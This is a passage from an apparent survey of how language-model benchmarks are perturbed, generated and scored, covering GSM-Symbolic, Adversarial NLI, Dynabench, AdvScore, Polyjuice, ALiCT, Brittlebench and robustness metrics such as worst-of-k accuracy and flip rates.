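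Rearranging a problem's text can also make answers longer. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on problems whose text was arranged around the edge of a rectangle, and solved none of them. Answers that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong, so some models may have run out of tokens before finishing the mathematics.

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the weaker models' reasoning is overfitted to ordinary formatting. Their scores can't establish this because they are based only on final answers, and a wrong answer could come from failing to decode the text or failing to solve the problem. A tester could also score the decoded text, then compare accuracy on correctly decoded problems with accuracy on the originals. Without that step, scrambling is better treated as a new, harder task than as a minor edit. GPT-5.4's small drop in accuracy is still informative, since the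 model had to both decode the text and solve the problem.

### New numbers and a recomputed answer

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of recomputation, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template included a way to calculate the new answer and conditions on the values, such as that a division must give a whole number. The paper generated 50 variants of each problem and tested 25 models.

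| Model | 100 original problems | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-trained) | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Llama3-8B (instruction-trained) | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |

Changing only the names in the problems lowered models' accuracy less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models had seen some of the original problems in training, and hypothesised that models imitate familiar solutions and can't reason logically.

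Critics, including Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, challenged this conclusion on statistical grounds. Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact. But a score of 87% on 100 problems has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, almost as large as Gemma2-9B's drop in score. Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged that their results are not significant under the test their critics prefer, but defended their own assumptions.

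They also found it striking that Gemma2-9B's scores differed by more than 12 points between the best and worst of the 50 sets of variants. Chance alone can produce such a spread. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each of 100 independent problems, its score will have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, which is more than the observed 3.0.

In a later analysis, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. They allowed each problem to have its own difficulty and took the size of the numbers into account:

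$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1V+\beta_2\gamma+u_q$$

*P* is the probability of a correct answer. *V* is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, so *β*₁ measures the effect of using a variant. *u*_q is the difficulty of problem *q*, and *γ* is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in the problem. For the problem about Dr Shah, *γ* is 1.08, and it would be 2.08 if she had seen 120 patients on Monday.

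Without *γ*, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant difference between originals and variants, even before correcting for the number of models tested. Five of these eight showed no significant difference under any of four other prompt formats.

The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after accounting for this, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. A model can plan the right steps and still make more mistakes when multiplying larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that the numbers stayed within a range the models could handle.

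The other 12 models showed no significant difference but may still have been affected, because 100 original problems are too few to detect a small drop. Most of the 25 models did better on the originals, but this isn't strong evidence of memorisation. They all took the same 100 problems, so anything that made those problems slightly easier, such as smaller numbers, would have helped every model.

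*GSM-Symbolic* also tested adding an irrelevant remark to each problem, which reduced the strongest models' accuracy much more. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1% and o1-preview's to 77.4%.

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, replaced the handwritten templates with an automatic process. One GSM8K problem says that Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and asks for the total. A language model writes this as a formula:

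$$\text{total}=n+\frac{n}{d}$$

With *n* = 48 and *d* = 2, the formula gives 72, which matches the gold answer. The process rejects any formula that fails this check. The language model then proposes new values, *n* = 30 and *d* = 5, and ordinary code calculates the new answer, 36. The language model lists the phrases to replace, and code makes the replacements, such as changing "half as many" to "a fifth as many".

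When changing a number in a problem, it is difficult to find every phrase that depends on it. If a problem includes chairs for "two people each" and, later, a statement that the rest "each had two people", changing only the first "two" makes the text inconsistent with the new answer. Barker and colleagues discarded doubtful items and kept 732 of 1,885 renumbered GSM8K problems.

They started only with problems that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had solved in their original form, and measured how far every model's score fell below 100%.

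| Model | 2,000 original problems | 732 renumbered problems | Published loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 points |

The starting point of 100% is correct only for GPT-OSS. Gemma4 and DeepSeek-R1 probably failed some of the 732 problems before the numbers changed, so their published losses are likely too high. Comparing the two accuracy columns gives losses of about 7 and 2 points, but these may be too low, because the 732 problems are probably easier than average. To measure the loss properly, a tester would compare each model's answers to the same 732 problems before and after the change.

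Even GPT-OSS's 12-point loss may not be entirely due to faulty reasoning. Barker and colleagues relied mainly on automatic checks, and they note that some apparent errors may be answers that were cut off or that their software couldn't read.

On two sets of shorter and more regular problems, all three models solved between 96.6% and 100% of the renumbered versions, so changing only the numbers did little harm when the problems were simple. The larger losses on GSM8K could come from its longer chains of reasoning, but they could also come from mistakes introduced when changing the numbers, which are harder to avoid because its wording is more varied.

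## Generating new text

A tester who edits an existing item already has a gold answer and some idea of how hard the item is and what it tests. For a new item, the tester has to establish all three separately. The four usual ways of generating items differ most in where the gold answer comes from.

| Method | Source of the gold answer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a whole item with the same meaning | The original item | The new wording is harder or loses a detail |
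| Filling a template or building from a formal structure | A calculation | The text doesn't match the calculation |
| People writing items against a live model | The writer, confirmed by other people | The items are unfair to that model |
| A language model writing to a specification | People, a program or another model | The writer and the checker make the same mistake |

Rewriting is a borderline case, since a paraphrase of an existing item counts as a modification. A paraphrase keeps the gold answer but may change the difficulty. "Patients can come in from nine o'clock, Monday to Friday" still gives 9 as the answer to "When does the clinic open on Tuesday?", but the question and the passage no longer share the words "the clinic". The new version will be harder for a model that relies on matching words.

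### Filling a template

A template fixes the wording and the calculation and leaves blanks for the details. Here is a simple one, with blanks in italics:

*Name* packs *n* *things* into boxes of *k* and gives away *g* of the boxes. How many *things* are left?

The answer is *n* − *gk*. The template also requires *n* to be a multiple of *k*, so that every box is full, and *g* to be smaller than the number of boxes.

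| Name | *n* | Things | *k* | *g* | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 48 | eggs | 6 | 3 | 30 |
| Tom | 84 | candles | 12 | 5 | 24 |
| Mei | 90 | tiles | 10 | 2 | 70 |
| Ana | 50 | eggs | 8 | 3 | Rejected: one box isn't full |
| Tom | 40 | candles | 10 | 5 | Rejected: there are only four boxes |

With four box sizes, three to nine boxes, 20 names and 10 kinds of object, this template produces 28,000 problems. A program could solve every one without using the words, because they all need the same two steps: multiply the last two numbers, then subtract the result from the first.

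To check their GSM-Symbolic templates, described in the last section, Mirzadeh and colleagues used software to confirm that the original numbers met the conditions and gave the original answer. People also read ten random problems from each template. After testing the models, the researchers reread any problem that fewer than two models had answered correctly, in case the problem itself was flawed.

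Researchers still use these templates. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) counts a problem as solved only if the model's final number exactly matches the computed answer. It also repeats the view that lower scores on the variants point to memorisation, which the later statistical analysis substantially weakened. *LPDS* (2026) adds names and objects to the templates by hand but keeps the original number ranges. It also uses two collections, FinChain and EngTrace, whose templates are not based on problems from an existing benchmark.

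Language models can write the templates too. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) describes TemplateGSM, for which GPT-4 wrote 7,473 templates. Filling them in gave about 7.47 million school mathematics problems with solutions that a program can verify.

*Reforming the Mechanism* concludes that this guarantees correctness, but a program can guarantee only that the calculation is correct. In one of the paper's examples, Rosy Plascencia sold 238 air fryers "to her friends" in April, and in May "they sold 119 air fryers". The template filled a blank with the wrong pronoun, so a reader could think that the friends made the May sales.

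### A high score without the ability

Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, tested whether success on generated items shows that a model has the intended ability. The items were football reports built from templates, with questions about events in the match. Each item had a second version in which a word such as "almost" meant that an event had not happened, as in "She almost scored a goal from 25 metres away", so the correct answer changed.

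Their measure leaves out the items that a model fails even without the added word:

$$\text{DICE}=\frac{\text{pairs with both versions right}}{\text{pairs with the unaltered version right}}$$

RoBERTa, trained on the SQuAD questions about Wikipedia, scored 11%. It scored 9% after 1,000 unaltered football reports were added to its training, so unfamiliarity with football reports did not cause the low scores. When 1,000 altered reports were added instead, it scored 92%.

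Schlegel and colleagues then moved the word so that it no longer cancelled the event, as in "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away." A model trained on 500 reports of each kind had a DICE score of 94% but answered only 0.03% of these control items correctly. It had apparently learned to skip any sentence containing such a word.

The generated reports compared well with real reports of American football games on other measures. The verbs of neighbouring sentences overlapped less (0.17 against 0.24), and the reports shared only slightly more vocabulary with each other (0.22 against 0.16). But these measures can't detect that the word "almost" always cancels an event. The control items could detect this, and they took little extra work to make because the same templates produced them.

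### Adversarial NLI

Templates test only for weaknesses that the tester thought of in advance. People who can try out sentences on a model may find others. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) organised such a search in three rounds. The task, as in SNLI, was to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither.

1. A paid writer received a passage and one of the three labels, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label.
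2. The model labelled the hypothesis at once, and the writer saw its probabilities. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
3. If the model was wrong, the writer suggested why. Two other people then labelled the item, and a third settled any disagreement between them. If the checkers did not support the writer's label, they could replace it, or the researchers discarded the item.
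4. The researchers trained a stronger model on the round's items and began the next round. They built the test sets only from confirmed errors.

One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, "by contrast with ranged weapons". The writer's hypothesis was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labeled the hypothesis as following from the passage, but two of the three checkers agreed with the writer that it contradicted the passage.

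| Round | Model | Items it got wrong | Errors confirmed by people | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more training | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, its confirmed error rate was 6.9%.

The gap between the two error columns shows why new items need checking. People left 38% of the apparent errors unconfirmed in the first round, and about half in the second and third rounds. Even after this check, an expert who read 500 items from each round found 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable.

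The writers' choices also affected which abilities were tested. Of the items the expert read, 38% in the first round involved numerical reasoning, but far fewer did in the third. A lower score in a later round could therefore reflect a different mixture of skills. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) addressed this by labelling every item in the three development sets by hand according to the kind of inference it required.

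### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a website for several tasks. In each round, people tried to fool one or more models and could see which words had influenced the answer. Other people checked the items that fooled a model. These items were then used to test current models and train new ones for the next round.

| Task | Rounds | Items | Confirmed error rate |
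|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Questions about a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Positive or negative opinion | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

These figures describe obsolete models and are hard to compare with one another. The inference items come almost entirely from the three Adversarial NLI rounds, for which Nie and colleagues report an overall confirmed error rate of 9.5%. The rates in the two papers must have different denominators, perhaps because only one includes every attempt.

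For the opinion task, some writers had to edit a real review and others wrote from scratch. The edited reviews had more varied language, even though the writers usually changed the originals substantially.

The method costs more than ordinary data collection. An Adversarial NLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for a checked SNLI item. Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models improved, because writers would need more attempts, but hoped that the harder tests would last longer.

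### Fairness to the model in the loop

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 items correctly, and their errors are independent. If a tester keeps only the 20 items that the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0 on them, while the second can expect to get about 16 right, or 80%. The models are equally good, so this difference comes entirely from how the tester selected the items.

Results from Adversarial NLI fit this pattern. The next table gives the accuracy of three models that Nie and colleagues trained on the same data, which included all three rounds.

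| Test items | Model in the loop | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | None | 90.4% | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| Round 1 | BERT | 57.4% | 67.6% | 73.8% |
| Round 2 | RoBERTa | 48.3% | 50.7% | 48.9% |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa | 43.5% | 48.3% | 44.4% |

RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on the items written against BERT, but by less than one point on those written against RoBERTa, where XLNet scored highest. The two sets of items also differ in their passages and difficulty, so selecting items against a particular model may not explain all of the drop in RoBERTa's lead.

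The effect was stronger before training on the second round. The RoBERTa models that the writers had faced scored 19.3% on that round's items, well below the 33% expected from guessing, while a BERT model scored 32.6%. Nie and colleagues reply that the writers had faced a randomly chosen copy of RoBERTa at each turn, so the weaknesses must belong to that type of model and not to a single copy. Their point is fair, but such a test would still distort comparisons between types of model.

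In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied selection with many more models. They took four existing datasets and filtered out items that were easy for one "adversary" model. They trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations and counted an item as easy if most of them got it right. They repeated this with 18 adversaries and tested every model on every filtered set.

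Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder items. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The scores were so close together that a few items could change the ranking, which also varied with the choice of adversary. A model usually fell several places when it was used as the adversary.

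The filtering also favoured items on which the original human annotators had disagreed. Some of these may be genuinely difficult, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong gold answer, because selecting items that models fail also selects faulty items.

Phang and colleagues found similar signs in Adversarial NLI and in a set of questions written to fool three reading-comprehension systems. They drew no firm conclusion about human-written items, because the 18 models they tested included only two of those the writers had tried to fool.

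Both papers suggest using several different models as adversaries. This spreads the disadvantage but doesn't remove it, since a model outside the group still has an advantage over those inside. It also doesn't fix items with doubtful gold answers. Phang and colleagues also advise testers not to use the adversary's own score to measure the test's difficulty.

Kiela and colleagues recommend testing models on the latest round, all earlier rounds and good fixed tests. To make this practical, *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that runs submitted models directly instead of relying on scores reported by their developers, so it can also run old models on new tests.

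### AdvScore

An item that fools models may simply be a bad item, so Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, also require that people can answer it. Their measure, AdvScore, starts with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the properties of each item together. The probability that a person or model with skill *β* answers an item correctly is

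$$P(\beta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\beta-\theta)}}$$

where *θ* is the item's difficulty and *γ* is its discriminability, or how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. The score of an item is

$$\text{AdvScore}=\frac{\mu}{1+\delta}\,(1+\kappa)$$

The margin *μ* is a skilled person's probability of success minus a skilled model's, where "skilled" means the average of those above their own group's mean. *δ* measures how much the probabilities vary among expert humans, and lowers the score if experts disagree. *κ* is a bonus for discriminability. Sung and colleagues define it through an integral that equals *γ* when *γ* is positive, so *κ* = 1 − *e*^(−*γ*) and the bonus never quite doubles the score.

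For example, an item might have *θ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 1, with a skilled person at *β* = 1 and a skilled model at *β* = 0. The person's chance of success is 0.62 and the model's is 0.38, so *μ* is 0.24. With *κ* = 0.63 and *δ* = 0.1, the item scores 0.36. A dataset's score is the average over its items.

| Dataset | Items | Margin *μ* | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia questions written for this study | 0.17 | 0.31 |
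| TrickMe | Earlier questions written to fool models | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Claims to check against evidence | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General knowledge questions, often with two steps | −0.12 | −0.21 |

A negative score means models did better than people. Sung and colleagues recalculated the scores with the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020 and then fell sharply, while FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores from 2022 on. The newest models they used were from the GPT-4 generation, so all four scores are probably lower now.

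AdvQA's questions came from a competition for trivia writers, who could see how several small models answered their questions. The writers produced 399 questions, and editors and competing teams removed the poor ones, leaving 182. None of the small language models the writers saw was among the ten models with published scores, which reduces the problem of selecting questions against one model.

The comparison between datasets is less reliable. AdvQA's human answers came partly from teams of trivia experts, while Bamboogle's came from online workers, one of whom replied "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. Some of the gap between the two scores may therefore be due to differences between these groups of people.

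The penalty for disagreement may also barely affect the ambiguous questions it is meant for. Sung and colleagues expect such a question to have a *γ* near 0, which gives every expert a probability of about 0.5. The probabilities then hardly vary, so *δ* is close to 0 and there is almost no penalty. The question still scores about 0, but only because its margin is also near 0.

### Polyjuice

People need minutes to write each test item, so testers have long tried to have language models write them instead. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences to produce variations of a given sentence. A control code specifies the kind of change, and the tester can also mark where it should occur. The examples below start from "A dog is embraced by the woman."

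| Control code | Result |
|---|---|
| negation | A dog is not embraced by the woman. |
| quantifier | Three dogs are embraced by the woman. |
| shuffle | A woman is embraced by the dog. |
| lexical | A dog is attacked by the woman. |
| resemantic | A dog is wrapped in a blanket. |
| insert | A dog is embraced by the little woman. |
| delete | A dog is embraced. |
| restructure | A dog is hugging the woman. |

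These are additions, deletions and modifications as defined earlier, but the tester specifies only the type of change and the model chooses the words. The codes don't determine the gold answer. For example, "restructure" is for changes of grammar, such as passive to active, but here it also reversed who was hugging whom. *AutoCAD* (2022) also points out that people still have to label Polyjuice's output.

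Polyjuice discards a sentence if GPT-2 assigns it a much lower probability than the original. Human raters judged 76% to 86% of the remaining sentences fluent, depending on the dataset. Other workers then labelled the sentences and rejected any that were not fluent. This took about 70% less effort than writing the sentences by hand.

To make contrast sets, the researchers kept only the sentences whose label had changed. An inference model scored 91.6% on the originals and 72.3% on the new versions, and got both right in 56.4% of cases. Accuracy dropped by similar amounts on contrast sets that experts wrote by hand.

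### ALiCT

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Testing Linguistic Capabilities of NLP Models*, tried to remove the human labelling as well. Their program, ALiCT, covers 25 linguistic capabilities taken from CheckList and from HateCheck, a similar suite for hate speech. A typical capability is recognising that a writer's present opinion outweighs a past one. ALiCT generates items in three stages:

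1. It searches a labelled dataset for suitable sentences, such as negative film reviews under 20 words.
2. It adds or replaces fixed phrases according to a rule that also sets the new label.
3. It compares the sentence's grammar with a large collection of text to find places where another word would fit. BERT suggests words, and ALiCT keeps those that are neutral, have the right part of speech and still satisfy the rule.

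In one case, the third stage changed "It is always enthralling" to "It is always beyond enthralling", and a classifier that had labelled the original correctly mislabelled the new version.

Lee and colleagues report that ALiCT exposed more failures than the earlier suites on 22 of the 25 capabilities. A capability counts toward the 22 if at least one model failed more items in ALiCT's suite than in the earlier one, and ALiCT's suites were often far larger. The table gives results for the BERT-based model on each task.

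| Capability | Earlier suite: failures | ALiCT: failures |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's opinion outweighs other people's | 3,741 of 8,528 (43.9%) | 152,009 of 533,575 (28.5%) |
| Hate expressed in a later clause | 108 of 140 (77.1%) | 37,022 of 55,609 (66.6%) |
| Opinion given as a question answered "yes" | 253 of 7,644 (3.3%) | 7,097 of 117,668 (6.0%) |

On the first two capabilities, the models failed a smaller share of ALiCT's items but had many more failures in total. For 12 of the 25 capabilities, every model tested had a higher failure rate on ALiCT's items, and for four, every model had a lower rate. Results for the other nine were mixed.

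Some of these failures come from errors in the test. When students labelled a sample of the items, they agreed with ALiCT on about 86% of the film reviews and 81% to 82% of the hate-speech items. Of the 53 disputed seed reviews (those from before the third stage), 30 came from source sentences whose sentiment was already unclear. Others were too long or ungrammatical.

Some of the rules produce doubtful labels. One takes the insult "This is junk food cinema at its greasiest", puts "I used to disagree with saying that" before it and adds "although now I like it" at the end. The rule labels the result as positive, but the last "it" could refer to the insult instead of the film. Another rule puts "I do not think that" before any sentence not labelled hateful and labels the result as hateful. This makes sense for a sentence praising a group of people, but the rule as published would also label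 "I do not think that the bus is late" as hate speech. The two models failed 86% and 59% of the items for that capability, but many of the answers counted as failures may have been right.

### When one model writes, answers and judges

ALiCT uses rules to assign labels, partly to avoid circularity. A program that judged whether a sentence has a certain meaning would need a language model, which is the kind of system being tested. Some circularity remains, because BERT suggests words in the third stage and BERT-based classifiers were among those tested.

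The risk is greatest when the same model writes the items, supplies the gold answers and marks the replies. Suppose a model misreads "half as many again" as "half as many". It writes a problem in which Dr Shah sees 12 patients on Monday and half as many again on Tuesday, and gives the total as 18. The correct total is 30, because half as many again as 12 is 18. The model answers 18 on its own test and marks itself right, but marks a better model's answer of 30 wrong. If 5% of the items contain such mistakes, the model that wrote the test can score 100%, while a perfect model scores 95%.

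A model that generates test items will probably repeat its mistakes when asked to check them. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and models trained on similar text may make many of the same ones. Phang and colleagues warned in 2021 that greater use of models in building tests could create a harmful feedback loop.

Testers can have people or ordinary code do one of the jobs, so that a language model doesn't both write the test items and check them. In FLUKE, GPT-4o wrote the altered items but people set the gold answers. In the study that changed the numbers in school mathematics problems, ordinary code checked the language model's formulas, though the researchers still had to discard more than half of the altered GSM8K problems.

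A tester can also choose the answer before writing the text. TreeCut, which builds price problems from a tree, sets the prices first and then writes the sentences that link them. Because no model has to solve the problem to produce the answer, TreeCut can generate chains of linked prices that are too long for the models under test to solve.

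## Scoring and comparing models

The way a tester summarises the answers can change which of two models appears more robust. In the invented example below, two models each answer 100 questions and then an edited version of each question. The table counts the pairs by whether the model answered the original and the edited version correctly.

| Original → edited | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 74 | 65 |
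| Right → wrong | 16 | 10 |
| Wrong → right | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 4 | 24 |

Model A gets 90 of the original questions right and Model B gets 75. The next table shows six derived measures. For the last one, the tester writes four more edited versions of every question.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after editing | Edited items right | 80% | 66% | A |
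| Absolute drop | Original accuracy minus accuracy after editing | 10 points | 9 points | B |
| Relative drop | Absolute drop divided by original accuracy | 11.1% | 12.0% | A |
| Attack success rate | Right → wrong, divided by originals right | 17.8% | 13.3% | B |
| Flip rate | Right → wrong plus wrong → right | 22% | 11% | B |
| Worst-of-5 accuracy | Right on all five edited versions | 45% | 58% | B |

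Absolute drop favours weak models, since a model that starts at 20% can lose no more than 20 points. Relative drop corrects for the starting score, but it lets newly right answers cancel newly wrong ones. The attack success rate counts only newly wrong answers. Flip rates, such as FLUKE's *U*, count changes in both directions.

Worst-of-5 accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly in all five versions, depends on how the model's errors are spread across questions. Model A fails different questions from one version to the next, so it answers few questions correctly in all five. Model B keeps failing the same questions, so its errors lower the score less.

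Someone who wants as many correct answers as possible should choose A, but B may suit someone whose users word the same question in many ways and must all get the same answer. Averaging over several tasks also requires choosing how to average, as the harmonic means in NoisyBench showed.

### Sixteen reading systems in a new order

The sixteen systems that Jia and Liang tested show how much a ranking can change. The table gives F1 scores and ranks for six of them. An ensemble combines several trained copies of a system.

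| System | Original | AddSent | Random approved sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 81.1 (1st) | 39.4 (joint 5th) | 49.8 (5th) |
| BiDAF (ensemble) | 80.0 (3rd) | 34.2 (12th) | 46.9 (9th) |
| Mnemonic Reader (single) | 78.5 (7th) | 46.6 (1st) | 56.0 (1st) |
| MPCM (single) | 77.0 (9th) | 40.3 (3rd) | 50.0 (4th) |
| DCR | 69.3 (15th) | 37.8 (8th) | 45.1 (12th) |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 (16th) | 23.2 (16th) | 30.4 (16th) |

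Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of systems and *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks. For the original and AddSent rankings of all sixteen systems, the squared differences add up to 374.5, which gives a correlation of 0.45. The correlation is 0.62 when a random approved sentence is used instead of the most damaging one.

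Some of this reordering means little, because the systems ranked 3rd to 8th on the originals were within 1.8 points of one another and a fresh sample of questions might have reordered them too. But the gap between Mnemonic Reader and the BiDAF ensemble went from 1.5 points in BiDAF's favour to 12.4 in Mnemonic Reader's, a change far too large to attribute to sampling. Jia and Liang suggest, but did not test, that a component of Mnemonic Reader that links distant parts of a text helped it find all the evidence for the true answer.

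The logistic regression baseline lost 27.2 points under AddSent, fewer than any other system. But its loss was only the tenth smallest as a share of its original score, and its score under AddSent was the lowest.

### Counting the worst of several variants

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving any version of a problem, independently each time. If there are five versions, its chance of solving them all is 0.95⁵, or 77%. With 20 versions it is 36%, and with 100 it is below 1%. The score falls even though the edits don't make the problem harder, because the tester gives the model more chances to fail and counts only the worst result.

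Under AddSent, counting the worst version instead of a random one inflated people's losses, accounting for about three-quarters of their 13.1-point drop. For the sixteen systems, it accounted for about a quarter of the drop (10.2 of 39.0 points), so most of their loss was real.

*From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) recommends reporting both average and worst-case scores. Its toolkit, RobTest, covers eight kinds of edit: typos, lookalike characters, sound-alike spellings, synonyms, words suggested by a language model, changed word endings, changed sentence structure and added distractors. For each original text, RobTest makes at least 100 altered versions at each of several strengths. The average score is the share of versions the model gets right. The worst-case score is the share of original texts for which the model gets every version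 right.

The next table gives the results for random typos, with a RoBERTa classifier and 1,000 film-review sentences.

| Strength of the edits | None | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 95.3 | 90.1 | 84.5 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Worst case | 95.3 | 35.5 | 13.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

At a strength of 0.1, the model handles most typos well, but a persistent attacker could find a damaging one for 86.5% of the sentences. If the model had an independent 84.5% chance of handling each version correctly, there would be almost no sentences for which it handled all 100 versions correctly. It did so for 13.5% of them, so some sentences must be much less vulnerable to typos than others.

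As edits get stronger, the worst-case score soon approaches zero for any model, so it is useless for comparing models at high strengths. Many of the strongest edits are also invalid. Chen and colleagues had people check the output of three published attacks, and between 20.0% and 31.5% of the items were valid.

RobTest therefore gives more weight to light edits. If *θ*₁ is the score for the strongest edits and *θ*ₙ the score for the lightest, it calculates

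$$V_1=\theta_1,\qquad V_t=\beta V_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

and reports *V*ₙ. With *β* = 0.5, the lightest edits count for half of the result and the next lightest for a quarter. For random typos, this gives 82.7 on the average measure and 21.4 on the worst case. Chen and colleagues advise a smaller *β* for risky applications, to emphasise strong edits, but in their formula a smaller *β* does the opposite.

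### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench to compare current models across many edits. Its 15 edits fall into four groups: six word changes and three each of padding, added context and paraphrase. The padding edits put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. The paraphrases change the vocabulary, change the sentence structure or freely rewrite the prompt.

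The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. The eight models tested are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, three sizes of Qwen3 and three Llama models. All of them now have stronger successors. The table shows average accuracy for three models under some of the edits.

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 74.0% | 78.5% |
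| Typos | 74.4% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Runs of spaces | 72.2% | 69.5% | 77.3% |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 76.8% | 73.2% | 62.0% |
| New sentence structure | 78.3% | 68.3% | 77.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 8B score almost the same before the text is edited. Claude Opus 4.5 leads by 4 points with typos and by 15 with quotation marks, while Qwen3 8B leads by 5 with runs of spaces. A tester who tried only one of these edits could have judged either model more robust, depending on the edit.

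GPT-5's minimal reasoning setting probably explains why it started below a much smaller open model.

Brittlebench summarizes each model's results by averaging four drops in score, one for the most harmful edit in each group. The average is 2.58 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.13 for GPT-5. The next table compares the published figures with an average that uses every edit in each group.

| Model | Worst edit in each group | All edits in each group |
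|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.58 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5 | 5.13 | 3.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.63 | 2.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.45 | 4.47 |

GPT-5 looks steadier than Qwen3 8B when only the worst edits count, but less steady when all edits count. Qwen3's large published drop comes mostly from quotation marks, while GPT-5 loses a few points under nearly every edit outside the padding group. The word-change group also has six edits, while the other groups have three each, so it has more chances to include a very harmful one.

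The headline drop of up to about 21% appears to come from Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% with quotation marks at both ends. That figure is in percentage points, and in relative terms the model's accuracy fell by about half.

Estimates from six benchmarks are quite uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the benchmarks, the 95% interval for the worst word change ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. These results therefore don't establish which model is more sensitive to word changes.

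In a case study with Qwen3 8B on MMLU, applying two edits one after the other lowered accuracy by as much as 45 points, and the order of the edits mattered. Adding more typos to a prompt lowered the accuracy of two larger models fairly steadily, while extra spaces and line breaks had irregular effects.

**Difficulty and wording.** Brittlebench also splits the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* the version of its wording. Then

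$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{wording}}$$

The first part is large if a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second is large if the model's success on a question depends on the wording. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

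For example, a model might answer four questions with four versions each. It gets every version right for two of the questions, half of them right for the third and none right for the fourth. Its overall accuracy is 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only on the third question does the correctness of its answers vary with the wording. The variance there is 0.25, or 0.0625 when averaged over the four questions. The brittleness score is 0.0625 / 0.234, or 27%.

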